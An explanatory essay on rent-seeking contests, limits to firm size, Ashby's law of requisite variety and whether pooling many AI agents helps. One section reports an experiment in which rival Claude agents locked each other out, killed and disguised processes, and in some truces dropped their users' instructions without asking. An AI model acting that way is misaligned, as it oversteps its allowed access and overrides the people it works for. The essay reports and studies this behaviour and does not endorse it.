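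### Paying to stay level

In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock modeled lobbying as a contest in which n equal rivals spend money to win a prize that only one can have, such as a monopoly license. Each rival's chance of winning is their share of the total spending.

If a rival spends x and the others spend S between them, the rival wins with probability x / (x + S). Another dollar is worth spending as long as it adds more than a dollar to the expected winnings, and what it adds is the prize times S / (x + S)². Setting this equal to 1 and letting everyone spend the same amount gives:

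spending per rival = prize × (n − 1) / n²

total spending = prize × (n − 1) / n

Intermediate Public Economics' *Rent-seeking and Tullock's model* works through an example in which three rivals compete for a €120 prize. Each spends €26.67, so together they spend €80, or two-thirds of the prize's value. Each has a one in three chance of winning, the same as if they had drawn lots for free. Measured by the winner's own ranking of the outcomes, winning amounts to about 1.6 bits of optimization either way. If all three halved their spending, their chances would stay the same and they would save €40 between them, but each would then be tempted to spend a little more. Ten rivals would together spend 90% of the prize's value, and a hundred would spend 99%.

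Before Tullock, economists generally assumed that rivals would together spend as much on competing for a prize as it was worth. According to Leininger, Tullock's was the first game-theoretic model in which they spend less. How much they spend depends on how the contest works. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that if rivals spend in turn, a small number of them is enough to use up nearly all of the prize's value. If they fight a series of battles, *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that their total effort is still below the value of the prize on average.

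Real behavior departs from the formula in both directions. People in laboratory contests tend to overspend, while spending on actual lobbying looks small relative to the stakes. Dickson and colleagues suggest that both could happen if each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. Rivals would then spend heavily on small prizes and proportionally less on large ones. It would also be wrong to treat all contest spending as waste.

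 Architects who compete for a commission, for example, may produce designs that somebody can use later.

AI agents can get into the same kind of race. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes agents that managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They began asking for a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

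### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, one player loses whatever the other gains, so their interests are completely opposed. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. This is not a potential game. The loser of any round could have gained 2 points by showing the other side, and four such switches in a row return both coins to their starting sides. A potential would have to rise by 2 points with each switch, so the same pair of sides would need two values 8 points apart, which is impossible.

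When both players are skilled, the average result moves toward the middle. Someone who shows heads 80% of the time will lose 80% of rounds to an opponent who notices, but someone who chooses at random loses only half on average, however clever the opponent is. Two experts therefore do no better against each other than two people who toss their coins. In some zero-sum games, though, the rules favor one side even when both play perfectly.

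The score in such a game covers only what the players are competing for. Tullock's contest is zero-sum if we look only at who gets the prize, but every euro the rivals spend makes them poorer as a group. The score also leaves out harm to bystanders. If the weightlifters hold their tug-of-war on someone's lawn, the rope may stay in the middle while they ruin the grass. The country whose dictators built a dam and then demolished it ended up poorer, because it had paid for both jobs.

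### Three agents and one program

Anthropic set up a conflict of this kind in August 2026. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model, working on separate virtual machines, had to convert the same Python program on a fourth machine into another language. One was told to use Rust, another Go and another TypeScript. At first, none of them knew about the others. The researchers watched each run for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each of six models.

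The agents quickly concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. They shut rivals out of the system, stopped their programs and disguised their own. The researchers sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Withdrawal:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to settle the matter.
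- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or not at all. Many of the agents that reached a truce apologized, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

The Mythos models often locked out their rivals before they looked for a peaceful solution, so these results don't show that more capable models are simply more cooperative. In some runs they won by force, reversed it and then agreed to a truce, and the final count includes only the truce. Anthropic concludes that cooperativeness and other abilities are separate, and that a more capable model may just use force sooner. Results from six models from one company can't show how closely the two are related in general, but they do show that skill at the task doesn't guarantee restraint.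 Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes similar evidence from more than 650 programming tasks for pairs of agents. One of the researchers attributes the agents' failures to a lack of coordination skills, despite their command of language.

Some truces also led to losses. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language gave the fastest program and to keep the winner. One Rust agent proposed the test partly because it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping." The agents whose languages lost politely abandoned their instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) objects that two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for. At least two of them would probably have been disappointed anyway, because there was only one program to convert. The more avoidable loss was that the agents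 chose the language without asking the users.

The same essay notes that the researchers created the conflict deliberately and gave the agents the administrative powers they used against each other. The results therefore show how such conflicts can unfold but don't measure how often they happen. Anthropic says the design was inspired by something it had seen in real use, but gives no details.

If three agents keep undoing each other's work for four hours, the program may end up in no particular language, with almost nothing achieved by each agent's own ranking. The agents have still used up the computing time, and anyone who relies on the program may have been unable to use it. One Mythos Preview agent worried about an endless fight leaving the working system unusable. Rivals can block each other's goals while still wasting effort and causing damage, which matters for any hope that competing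 AI systems would keep each other in check.

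## Why do firms stop growing?

If the three rivals for the €120 prize merged into one firm, they would have nobody to bid against and could keep the €80 they would otherwise spend on the contest. By the same reasoning, putting a whole economy under one management would end all the contests inside it. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why this doesn't happen.

Coase began with the opposite puzzle of why firms exist at all if prices can coordinate everyone. A worker moves from one department to another because a manager gave an order, not because prices changed. Coase argued that using a market has costs, since buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many such deals with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

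Organizing people within a firm can save money, but Coase gave three reasons why the savings may shrink as the firm grows. Each extra transaction may cost more to organize than the last. Managers with more to oversee may make more mistakes about where people and materials are most useful. And some people prefer small firms, so large ones may have to pay more for the same work. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. For example, a bakery will mill its own flour only if running a mill is less trouble than dealing with millers.

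*Diseconomies of Scale* quotes the economist George Stigler, who reasoned that small companies would soon disappear if size were a great advantage. Their survival is only weak evidence of a limit on company size, since some markets are too small for a large company to bother with. Later researchers looked more closely at what goes wrong as a group grows.

### Where the effort goes

One problem is that people have to spend time talking to each other. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of five has 10 possible conversations, a team of ten has 45 and a team of fifty has 1,225. Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, made this point in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends one of those hours talking to each colleague. Ten people have 310 hours left for other work, and twenty have 420. Adding a twenty-second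 person would lower the total, and a team of 41 would have no hours left. Such losses of time, information and effort are called coordination costs. New members also need help from people who are already busy, which is one reason for Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

A team can avoid most of these conversations by splitting into groups. Twenty people have 190 pairs, but if they form four groups of five and only the leaders talk across groups, 46 remain. The leaders then have to pass information on, and some of it gets lost.

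Oliver Williamson modeled this loss in 1967, and *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes and extends his model. Each subordinate carries out a fraction a of what their superior intends. A firm with n levels has n − 1 handovers, so a fraction aⁿ⁻¹ of the top manager's intentions reaches the bottom. If 90% survives each of five handovers, 59% reaches the bottom. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In one of them, 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and the picture ended up as a cat.

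Losses like these can stop a firm from growing even though every new level brings in many more workers. Suppose every manager has ten subordinates, and a worker costs 60% of what they would produce if they did exactly what the top manager intended. If we ignore the managers' pay and count one fully directed worker's output as 1, the firm does best with five levels:

| Levels | Workers at the bottom | Useful output per worker | Firm's surplus |
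|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 129 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.66 | 561 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 0.59 | −951 |

Managers with fewer subordinates have more time for each of them, but the firm then needs more levels. A firm with a hundred workers needs three levels, including the workers, if each manager has ten subordinates, and four if each has five.

How much gets lost seems to depend on the kind of instruction. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used questionnaires from 215 departments to compare control over results with control over behavior. Control over results passed through three levels with little loss, but control over behavior showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. A sales target, for example, may change less as it passes down the hierarchy than a request to be patient with customers. Calvo and Wellisz objected in 1978 that a tall hierarchy need not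 limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking their work. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this argument, citing a mathematical refutation from 1981.

Even people who understand their instructions may not try hard. In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström analyzed teams whose members can all see the joint result but not each other's effort. Suppose ten partners share their firm's income equally. One of them could earn the firm $100 by working an extra hour, but would want at least $30 to give up the time. That partner's share is only $10, so they go home, and the ten are $70 worse off overall. No other way of dividing the income solves this for everyone, because each partner would have to receive the full $100 from their own extra hour, and the shares can't add up to more than 100%. The team can solve the problem by bringing in an outsider who pays everyone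 well if they reach a target and keeps the money if they don't. The partners would find it hard to do this alone, because after a failure they would be tempted to share out the money anyway.

Experiments have found both kinds of loss. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, had people pull on a rope alone and in groups, and published his results in 1913. In his best-known figures, people in groups of eight each pulled about half as hard as they did alone, and eight people together pulled no harder than seven. We can't tell from these figures whether people were trying less or just pulling at slightly different moments.

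The psychologists Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) separated the two explanations by making some people believe they were shouting in a group when they were alone. The volunteers wore blindfolds and headphones and were asked to shout as loudly as they could. Groups of six reached only 36% of the noise that their members' solo shouts would have predicted. People who merely thought that five others were shouting with them reached 74% of their solo noise. Because they were actually shouting alone, their lower volume must have come from reduced effort. The rest of the real groups' loss came from poor coordination, including sound waves that partly canceled out.

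### What firms gain from size

Firms grow despite these losses because size also has advantages, the most familiar being specialization. Adam Smith described ten workers who made 48,000 pins a day by dividing the job into steps. He doubted that any of them, working alone and without training, could have made even twenty a day.

A group can also process information faster than one person. To add up the sales of 1,024 branches, one accountant would have to do 1,023 additions in a row. If 512 accountants each add a pair of figures, half of them then add pairs of the results, and so on, the total is ready after ten rounds. The group does the same number of additions but finishes in about a hundredth of the time. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites the economist Roy Radner's 1993 work on information-processing hierarchies as showing that an efficient design can make output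 per person rise with size.

Luis Garicano showed in 2000 how a hierarchy can save its experts' time by sending them only the hard problems. In a clinic, for example, nurses might be able to treat nine out of ten patients and send the rest to a doctor. If the doctor sees patients as quickly as a nurse does, one doctor can support ten nurses, and only one of the eleven has to study medicine. The nurses handle nine-tenths of the cases without the doctor, whereas in Williamson's model all the work depends on instructions from the top.

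### Cities and companies

Researchers often summarize the balance of these forces with a single exponent:

output = constant × (number of people)^exponent

With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of people doubles output. With 1.15, it multiplies output by 2.22, so each person produces 11% more. With 0.9, it multiplies output by 1.87, so each person produces 7% less. An exponent above 1 therefore makes a group superadditive in output, but it doesn't make the group superadditive in bits, since doubling output is not the same as doubling bits.

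Cities have some of the highest exponents. *How the geometry of cities determines urban scaling laws* gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.2 for economic output, patents and crime. The range for roads, cables and petrol stations is about 0.8 to 0.9, so larger cities need less infrastructure per person. *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations* describes the best-known work on the subject, by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, which found this pattern in data from the United States, Germany and China.

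An exponent of 1.15 implies that a city of ten million should produce 41% more per person than a city of one million. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, therefore warn against ranking cities by output per person, because that measure mixes the general effect of size with whatever a particular city does well or badly. The exponent also doesn't prove that size causes the higher output, since ambitious people may move to large cities and would perhaps have earned more than average anywhere.

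Geoffrey West, one of Bettencourt's co-authors, has argued that companies follow the opposite pattern, with sales and profits growing more slowly than headcount. *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (2021) applies the scaling approach to more than 30,000 American companies and 3,000 Chinese ones, and explains their growth by the flow of capital from profits and financing. But headcount is a rough measure of a company's size. If a company replaces its own cleaners with an outside firm, it has fewer employees and the same sales, so its sales per employee rise even though nobody has become more productive.

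Cities may do better because they don't have to act as one organization. Residents choose whom to work with and don't have to pass instructions through the mayor. But nobody directs the additional output toward a goal, and large cities have both more patents and more crime per person.

### The dispute over open-source teams

Researchers can study teams more closely in open-source software projects, which keep a public record of every change, but they have drawn opposite conclusions from these records.

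*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) studied 164 software projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. It divided each project's history into five-day periods, counted the developers active in each one, and measured output by the number of commits (batches of changes that a developer submits together). On average, output grew in proportion to the number of active developers raised to the power of about 4/3, so doubling the number of developers multiplied output by about 2.5.

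They suggested that one contribution can trigger others, as when a new feature attracts someone to fix its bugs. Their other explanation, which doesn't require teamwork, is that a larger group is more likely to include one of the few developers who do most of the work on a typical project. A coming deadline could also raise the exponent by bringing in more people and making each work harder in the same week.

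Ingo Scholtes and colleagues found in 2016 that larger teams were less productive. They studied 58 projects with more than 50 contributors each and measured output by the number of characters developers changed per week. They counted anyone who had contributed in the past 295 days as a team member. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports the resulting exponents, which imply that doubling the team lowered output per member by about 45%, but output per developer active that week by only 22%. Much of the apparent loss depends on whether people who have stopped contributing still count as members.

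Maillart and Sornette replied that the two groups had studied different kinds of projects. Most of the projects in the 2014 sample had fewer than 50 contributors, and the advantage of size faded once 30 to 50 developers were active. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this explanation by applying each group's method to the other's projects. They counted the projects in which larger teams produced more per person:

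| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Sornette's, corrected | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, corrected | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The choice of method made far more difference than the choice of projects, and Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. Sornette's group seems to have kept only the periods in which output clearly changed with team size, which removed many cases where extra developers made little difference. Gut and Goldman corrected this by keeping all the periods. Scholtes's group included the early days of each project, when a few developers often upload code they wrote before the public record began, which makes small teams look extremely productive. Gut and Goldman corrected this by leaving out the first 330 days. The methods still disagree after these corrections,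 but by much less.

A larger study co-authored by Scholtes supports the less optimistic view. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) chose 201 projects so that small and large teams were well represented, and measured productivity in eight ways, from the number of commits to the complexity of the code. After they adjusted for how developers worked together, doubling a team's size was associated with a 22% to 30% fall in output per member, so a team twice as large would still produce 40% to 56% more in total. Developers were also less productive when a larger share of their edits were to other people's code, as one would expect if coordination takes time and effort.

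Team size alone explained less than 15% of the differences in productivity. Adding two measures of who edited whose code raised this to nearly half. How a team organizes its work may therefore matter more than its size. None of these studies measured code quality, and a developer who replaces a thousand clumsy lines with ten elegant ones may help the project more than someone who adds a thousand lines.

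An experiment can at least ensure that everyone does the same job. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* examined 47 teams of up to 32 people as they mapped reports of damage from a disaster. People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, much as the volunteers shouted less loudly when they thought they had company. But people collaborated more in larger teams, and the largest teams outperformed the same number of people working independently.

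### A model with a threshold

*Organizing Intelligence*, which Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind published in October 2026, combines these opposing forces in a model of how AI could change firms. It separates competence, which is how well workers do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together as the firm grows. In the main example, a firm with m workers and average coordination y produces:

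output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The last term combines what workers gain by building on each other's work with what they lose by splitting their attention. When y is below 1, this term shrinks as the firm grows. Output per worker therefore rises at first, peaks and then falls. The peak is at:

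best size = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

A firm's best size is six workers when coordination is 0.75, 16 or 17 when it is 0.9, and 174 when it is 0.99. Competence doesn't appear in the formula for best size, so if every worker became twice as competent, the firm would produce twice as much but its best size would stay the same.

The example has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers with the opposite scores. All have coordination of 0.75. A firm's competence depends mostly on its weaker skill, so a coder produces only 3.6 units alone and 5.0 in a firm of six coders. Two mixed firms, each with three coders and three writers, produce 13.8 units per person, or 165.3 in total. Merging them into one firm of twelve would lower the total to 158.9.

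Imas and colleagues then add two coordinators, who score only 1 at both tasks but have coordination of 0.97. With one in each firm, the best size rises to seven and total output to 182.0. Each coordinator thus adds more than eight units, although either would produce little more than two units working alone and would rank last on a test of individual skill.

If coordination (y) exceeds 1, firms have no limit on size. A firm of a million workers produces about 32% more per worker than a firm of a thousand if y is 1.04, and about 24% less if y is 0.96. In the model, if y for AI is below 1, a growing market fills up with more firms of limited size, but if it is above 1, one giant firm ends up with nearly all production. For very large firms, y is also the exponent that relates total output to size. The threshold of 1 therefore lies between the exponent for cities, about 1.15, and the roughly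 0.5 to 0.6 implied by Gote's results for open-source teams.

Copies of one AI model might cross the threshold because they could avoid several problems that limit human firms. They represent information the same way, so one copy can hand over its entire working state instead of a summary, which would reduce the losses Williamson described. They may all pursue the same objective, with no careers of their own to advance, which would ease Holmström's problem. But they also share strengths and weaknesses, so they can't make up for each other's gaps as the coders and writers do.

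Imas and colleagues consider today's AI models fairly poor at coordinating. They cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed 41% to 87% of their tasks because of lost context, conflicting aims and faulty checking. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who in September 2026 credited coordination between agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* finds that the failures in 1,642 runs of such teams fit almost perfectly into the standard categories of problems in organizing people. These results describe current systems and don't rule out better coordination later.

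Imas and colleagues stress that the model is not a forecast. They chose the formula and its numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data on real firms. The example also assumes that workers coordinate equally well in a group of any size, so if a team of fifty has coordination above 1, a team of fifty million does too. Real teams of AI agents may coordinate well up to some size and then run into a problem that smaller teams never had.

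Better coordination could also make firms smaller. *The Headless Firm* (2026) models an economy in which AI agents work together through shared technical standards, so the cost of connecting them grows only in proportion to their number. It predicts a competitive market of highly specialized agents instead of one giant firm. Coase observed that the telephone made it easier both to manage a distant branch and to do business with a distant supplier, and concluded that it would make firms larger only if it reduced the cost of managing by more than the cost of using the market. Similarly, if an AI agent can hire another company's agent as cheaply and reliably as it can start a copy of itself, a firm has little reason to own all the agents it uses.

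## How complex must an institution be to control what it governs?

A firm with many capable workers can still fail because it has too few ways to respond to what happens to it. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, turned this idea into a mathematical limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organizations. Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of distinct states something can be in. His law of requisite variety gives the minimum number of distinct responses a controller needs to counter the disturbances it faces.

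### A greenhouse with one heater

Suppose a gardener wants to keep a greenhouse at a steady temperature with a heater that adds 5 degrees. The disturbance is the weather, and the table shows the temperature inside:

| Outside | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 5° | 10° |
| 10° | 10° | 15° |
| 15° | 15° | 20° |
| 20° | 20° | 25° |

No temperature appears twice in the same column, so each heater setting can produce a given indoor temperature on only one kind of day, and two settings can produce it on two kinds at most. Across four kinds of day, the greenhouse will therefore have at least two different temperatures, such as 10° and 20°. A heater that could add 0, 5, 10 or 15 degrees would keep the greenhouse at 20° every day.

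In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Four kinds of day have 2 bits of variety and two heater settings have 1, so at least 1 bit remains.

Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* also subtracts a term for buffering, which reduces variety without any active response. If thick walls made the four outside temperatures feel like two, a heater with two suitable settings would be enough. Buffering can therefore let a controller work with less variety than the disturbances, though people often quote a stronger law, under which it needs at least as much. The counterexample given is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons of many kinds.

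*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) points out that variety is also not sufficient for control. A heater that could add 0, 20, 40 or 60 degrees would have four settings too, but it couldn't produce the same temperature on any two kinds of day. Fewer outcomes aren't always better, either. If the gardener wants 20°, it makes sense to turn the heater on whenever it is colder than 20° outside. This produces three temperatures (10°, 15° and 20°) instead of two, but they are closer to the target.

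### When two controllers' variety adds up

A heater with an on/off switch has 1 bit of variety. Whether two heaters have 2 bits depends on how they fit together:

| Heaters | Possible increases | Combined variety |
|---|---|---|
| 5° and 10°, separate switches | 0, 5, 10, 15 | 2 bits |
| 5° and 5°, separate switches | 0, 5, 10 | 1.6 bits |
| 5° and 10°, one shared switch | 0, 15 | 1 bit |
| 5° and 10°, the second one broken | 0, 5 | 1 bit |

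The bits add up only if people can set each heater independently and every combination has a different effect. Institutions often fail to meet the second condition. If a permit needs two officials' signatures, three of the four combinations of answers lead to a refusal, so the officials have only 1 bit between them.

### What a controller has to know

A gardener with a four-setting heater and no thermometer can't keep the greenhouse any steadier than one with no heater at all. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a general limit of this kind in 2000. It compares open-loop control, where the controller acts without observing the system, with feedback, where it observes first. As Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, express it, each bit of information gathered can remove at most one more bit of uncertainty:

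uncertainty removed with feedback ≤ most that open-loop control could remove + information gathered

Suppose a lamp is as likely to be on as off, and pressing a button toggles it. Someone who can't see the lamp faces 1 bit of uncertainty about its final state whether or not they press the button. Someone who looks first can always leave it off, so 1 bit of information removes 1 bit of uncertainty. If there is a separate "off" button, nobody needs to look. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* makes the same distinction between earplugs, which work without information about the noise, and noise-cancelling headphones, which have to detect a sound to cancel it.

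The limit applies to the total, and some bits of information help much more than others. In a game from the same essay, a computer picks a string of five binary digits at random and a player enters a guess. A correct guess turns the string into all zeros, and a wrong guess leaves it unchanged. The player wants the final string to be as predictable as possible. The string starts with 5 bits of uncertainty. A good player who knows none of the digits can reduce this to 4.94 bits, and one who knows the first digit can reduce it to 4.85. Knowing four digits leaves 2.83 bits, and knowing the fifth as well leaves none.

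Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define the open-loop term as the most that a controller could achieve without observing the system, from any starting situation and not just the actual one. This scope matters because observing the system narrows down the possibilities, and a fixed response may work unusually well on the ones that remain.

### How one bit can unlock many

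John Wentworth asked in an online forum how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. According to *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, the answer is arbitrarily many, which seems to contradict Touchette and Lloyd.

Suppose ten switches control ten lamps, but all the lamps stay dark unless an eleventh switch is in the correct one of its two positions. A controller who knows the correct position can produce any of 1,024 patterns, which is 10 bits of choice, but one who has to guess gets the desired pattern only half the time. Wentworth measured optimization by how much an observer can learn from the outcome about the controller's randomly assigned goal, and by that measure the guesser achieves only about 5 bits. One bit of knowledge about the eleventh switch therefore adds about 5 bits of optimization, and with a million lamps it would add about half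 a million.

Both results are correct because they measure different things. A person who guesses the position and always aims for the same pattern gets either that pattern or darkness, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the correct position removes only that bit. The 5-bit gain is in the range of results the person can choose from. Yudkowsky's measure behaves more like Wentworth's here. If all patterns are equally likely by default and the person ranks darkness last, they score 10 bits with the knowledge and an average of 5 without it.

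The essay acknowledges that such gains are possible only where the world is already set up like a lock. The person also has to know the rules, such as which switch controls which lamp. One commenter would give most of the credit to whoever built the switch. Similarly, a finance minister may be able to change every household's taxes with one signature, but only because thousands of officials are ready to act on it.

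Touchette and Lloyd's measure also doesn't reflect whether a predictable outcome is a good one. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* gives the example of someone who has to go out when there is an even chance of rain. They can make the outcome perfectly predictable by staying at home, without checking the weather, but they then fail at the task. The bound therefore can't show that a person who goes out suitably equipped 99% of the time knows anything about the weather. The essay proves a similar bound, with a correction term, for how closely a controller approaches a chosen goal, and this bound does show that the person must have some information.

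### Does a good controller need a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970) make a more ambitious claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes uncertainty about outcomes.

Conant and Ashby first prove that an optimal gardener always gets the same indoor temperature from the same weather. If a gardener sometimes responds to the same weather in two ways that lead to different temperatures, always choosing the response that leads to the more common temperature would make the outcomes more predictable. That gardener therefore isn't optimal. If several heater settings give the same result in the same weather, the gardener can drop all but one of them. This leaves a rule that assigns one setting to each outside temperature, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

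This is much less than most people mean by a model. A rule that assigns the same setting to every temperature would qualify if it were optimal. Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that critics have objected to the loose definitions of "model" and "goodness" and to a proof that doesn't clearly establish the main claim. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in the real world.

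Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem by changing what counts as a model. An observer decides which states are good, such as a room temperature between 19° and 25°. An agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the system stays in good states forever. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which the agent updates as its sensor readings change. These beliefs may be trivial: if a greenhouse's walls are thick enough to keep it warm without a heater, its only "belief" might be that the weather is within the usual range.

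*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) addresses the separate question of how much a controller's behavior reveals about its environment. It considers environments with n states and m actions, where all possible dynamics are equally likely at first. Observing an optimal policy, a rule that assigns the best action to each state, provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. For ten states and four actions that is 20 bits, just enough to list one action for each state. A full description of the environment would need the outcome probabilities for all 40 combinations of state and action.

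### How a small office governs a large city

Suppose a city has 1,000 streets, and each may or may not have a pothole. That is 1,000 bits of variety, far more than a mayor could deal with personally. The British management consultant Stafford Beer applied Ashby's law to this kind of problem. According to *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), Beer stressed that a system needs enough variety to be viable. A head office can try to have enough by reducing the variety that reaches it or by amplifying its own.

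Reports, categories and rules reduce incoming variety. If the mayor receives only the total number of potholes, there are 1,001 possible reports, or about 10 bits. This may be enough to set a budget, but not to send a repair crew to the right street. A rule that the city fills only holes deeper than five centimeters spares the mayor many decisions. Such methods work well when the cases they group together need the same treatment. Otherwise, they hide differences that matter from the mayor's office.

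Delegation amplifies the office's variety. If an inspector on each of 1,000 streets decides whether to order a repair, the city can respond in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways. The inspectors' bits add up because their decisions are independent and each affects a different street. Like buyers and sellers responding to prices, the inspectors can also use local knowledge, some of which would be lost if they had to report it up a hierarchy.

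But inspectors who each look after one street may respond badly to a flood. *The Inherent Instability of Disordered Systems* (2018) describes this as a trade-off between coordination and flexibility. Suppose ten crews each choose between two jobs. If they choose independently, they have 10 bits of variety, but each choice moves only one crew. If they all follow one order, they have only 1 bit, but that one choice moves all ten. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* proves a sum rule, under which the variety at every scale, from one crew to ten, adds up to 10 in both arrangements. A city can't get the most coordination and the most flexibility from the same crews at once, though emergency powers may let it switch from one arrangement to the other.

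Beer tried to combine local freedom with central direction in his viable system model, which he presented in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). The model has five functions: doing the work, coordinating the units that do it, managing their shared resources, planning for changes outside, and setting overall policy. Each working unit has the same five functions on a smaller scale, so it can solve most of its problems without involving head office.

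In 1971, Salvador Allende's government in Chile invited Beer to help manage the industries it was nationalizing. Their Project Cybersyn connected state-run factories to the capital by telex. Its software was designed to detect unusual production figures and give a factory time to solve a problem before alerting anyone above it. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where goods were scarce and to direct the trucks still operating.

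The strike showed that a fast communication network can help a government through a crisis. People with telex machines could have done much the same without the software or the theory, so the strike did not test Beer's model. The project's operations room was still a prototype when the army overthrew Allende in September 1973. Cybersyn therefore left open whether Beer's methods could manage an economy in normal times.

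### Is the law useful for real institutions?

Variety is easy to count in invented examples. The greenhouse has four kinds of day, but a gardener who measured to a tenth of a degree would count 151 over the same range. *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, an essay on Graham Berrisford's website, describes applying the law to institutions or nations as more of an art than a science. Defenders of the law can reply that variety was always meant to depend on the observer. The essay explains that in Ashby's approach, an observer starts with a goal and works out which variables affect it. This makes counting possible, but two observers with different goals may still disagree about whether the same institution has enough variety.

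Another objection is that the law is close to a tautology. Once we assume that the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes, the law follows by counting. Principia Cybernetica itself calls the law very simple and a matter of common sense, but points out that it sets an upper limit on what a controller can control. Such a limit can rule out a design before anyone builds it. For example, a mayor who can only order repairs on every street or on none cannot repair just the streets that need it.

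The law is less useful for explaining failures. It doesn't determine whether two disturbances need different responses, which is a question of fact. Someone who counts the disturbances only after an institution has failed can nearly always find a distinction that it should have made.

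## Does pooling the judgments of many AI agents help?

One way to use many AI agents is to give each a different job, as a city does when it puts an inspector on every street. A simpler way is to ask them all the same question and combine their answers.

In repeated sampling, a program asks a language model the same question many times. The model generates its words partly at random, so the answers can differ. If a reliable test for a good answer exists, as it often does for computer code, the program keeps an answer that passes. In majority voting, the program keeps the most common answer. In debate, the agents read each other's answers and revise their own, usually before a vote.

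Under the jury theorem, voting between two answers helps only if voters are right more than half the time. When a question has many possible answers, voting can help even if agents are right less often than that. If three of ten agents reach the right number and the other seven each give a different wrong number, the right number gets the most votes, but it loses if four of the seven give the same wrong number.

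In 2024, *More Agents Is All You Need* claimed that sampling and voting gave steady gains as the number of agents grew. Other papers from 2024 and 2025 found that adding agents didn't help.

### What thirty agents are worth

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for a common measure that could explain such differences. They ran teams of 1 to 30 agents on three hard tests. Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice, under one of three conditions:

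- **Debate:** agents saw their teammates' answers.
- **Self-correction:** each agent saw only its own earlier answer, presented like a teammate's.
- **Irrelevant text:** agents saw answers to other questions.

The main measure was the diversity of the final answers, expressed as an effective team size. Thirty agents that all give the same answer count as one, and thirty that split evenly between two answers count as two. Thirty copies of the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored as follows:

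| Test | Debate | Self-correction | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Hard) | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 |
| Number problems (GSM-Hard) | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 |

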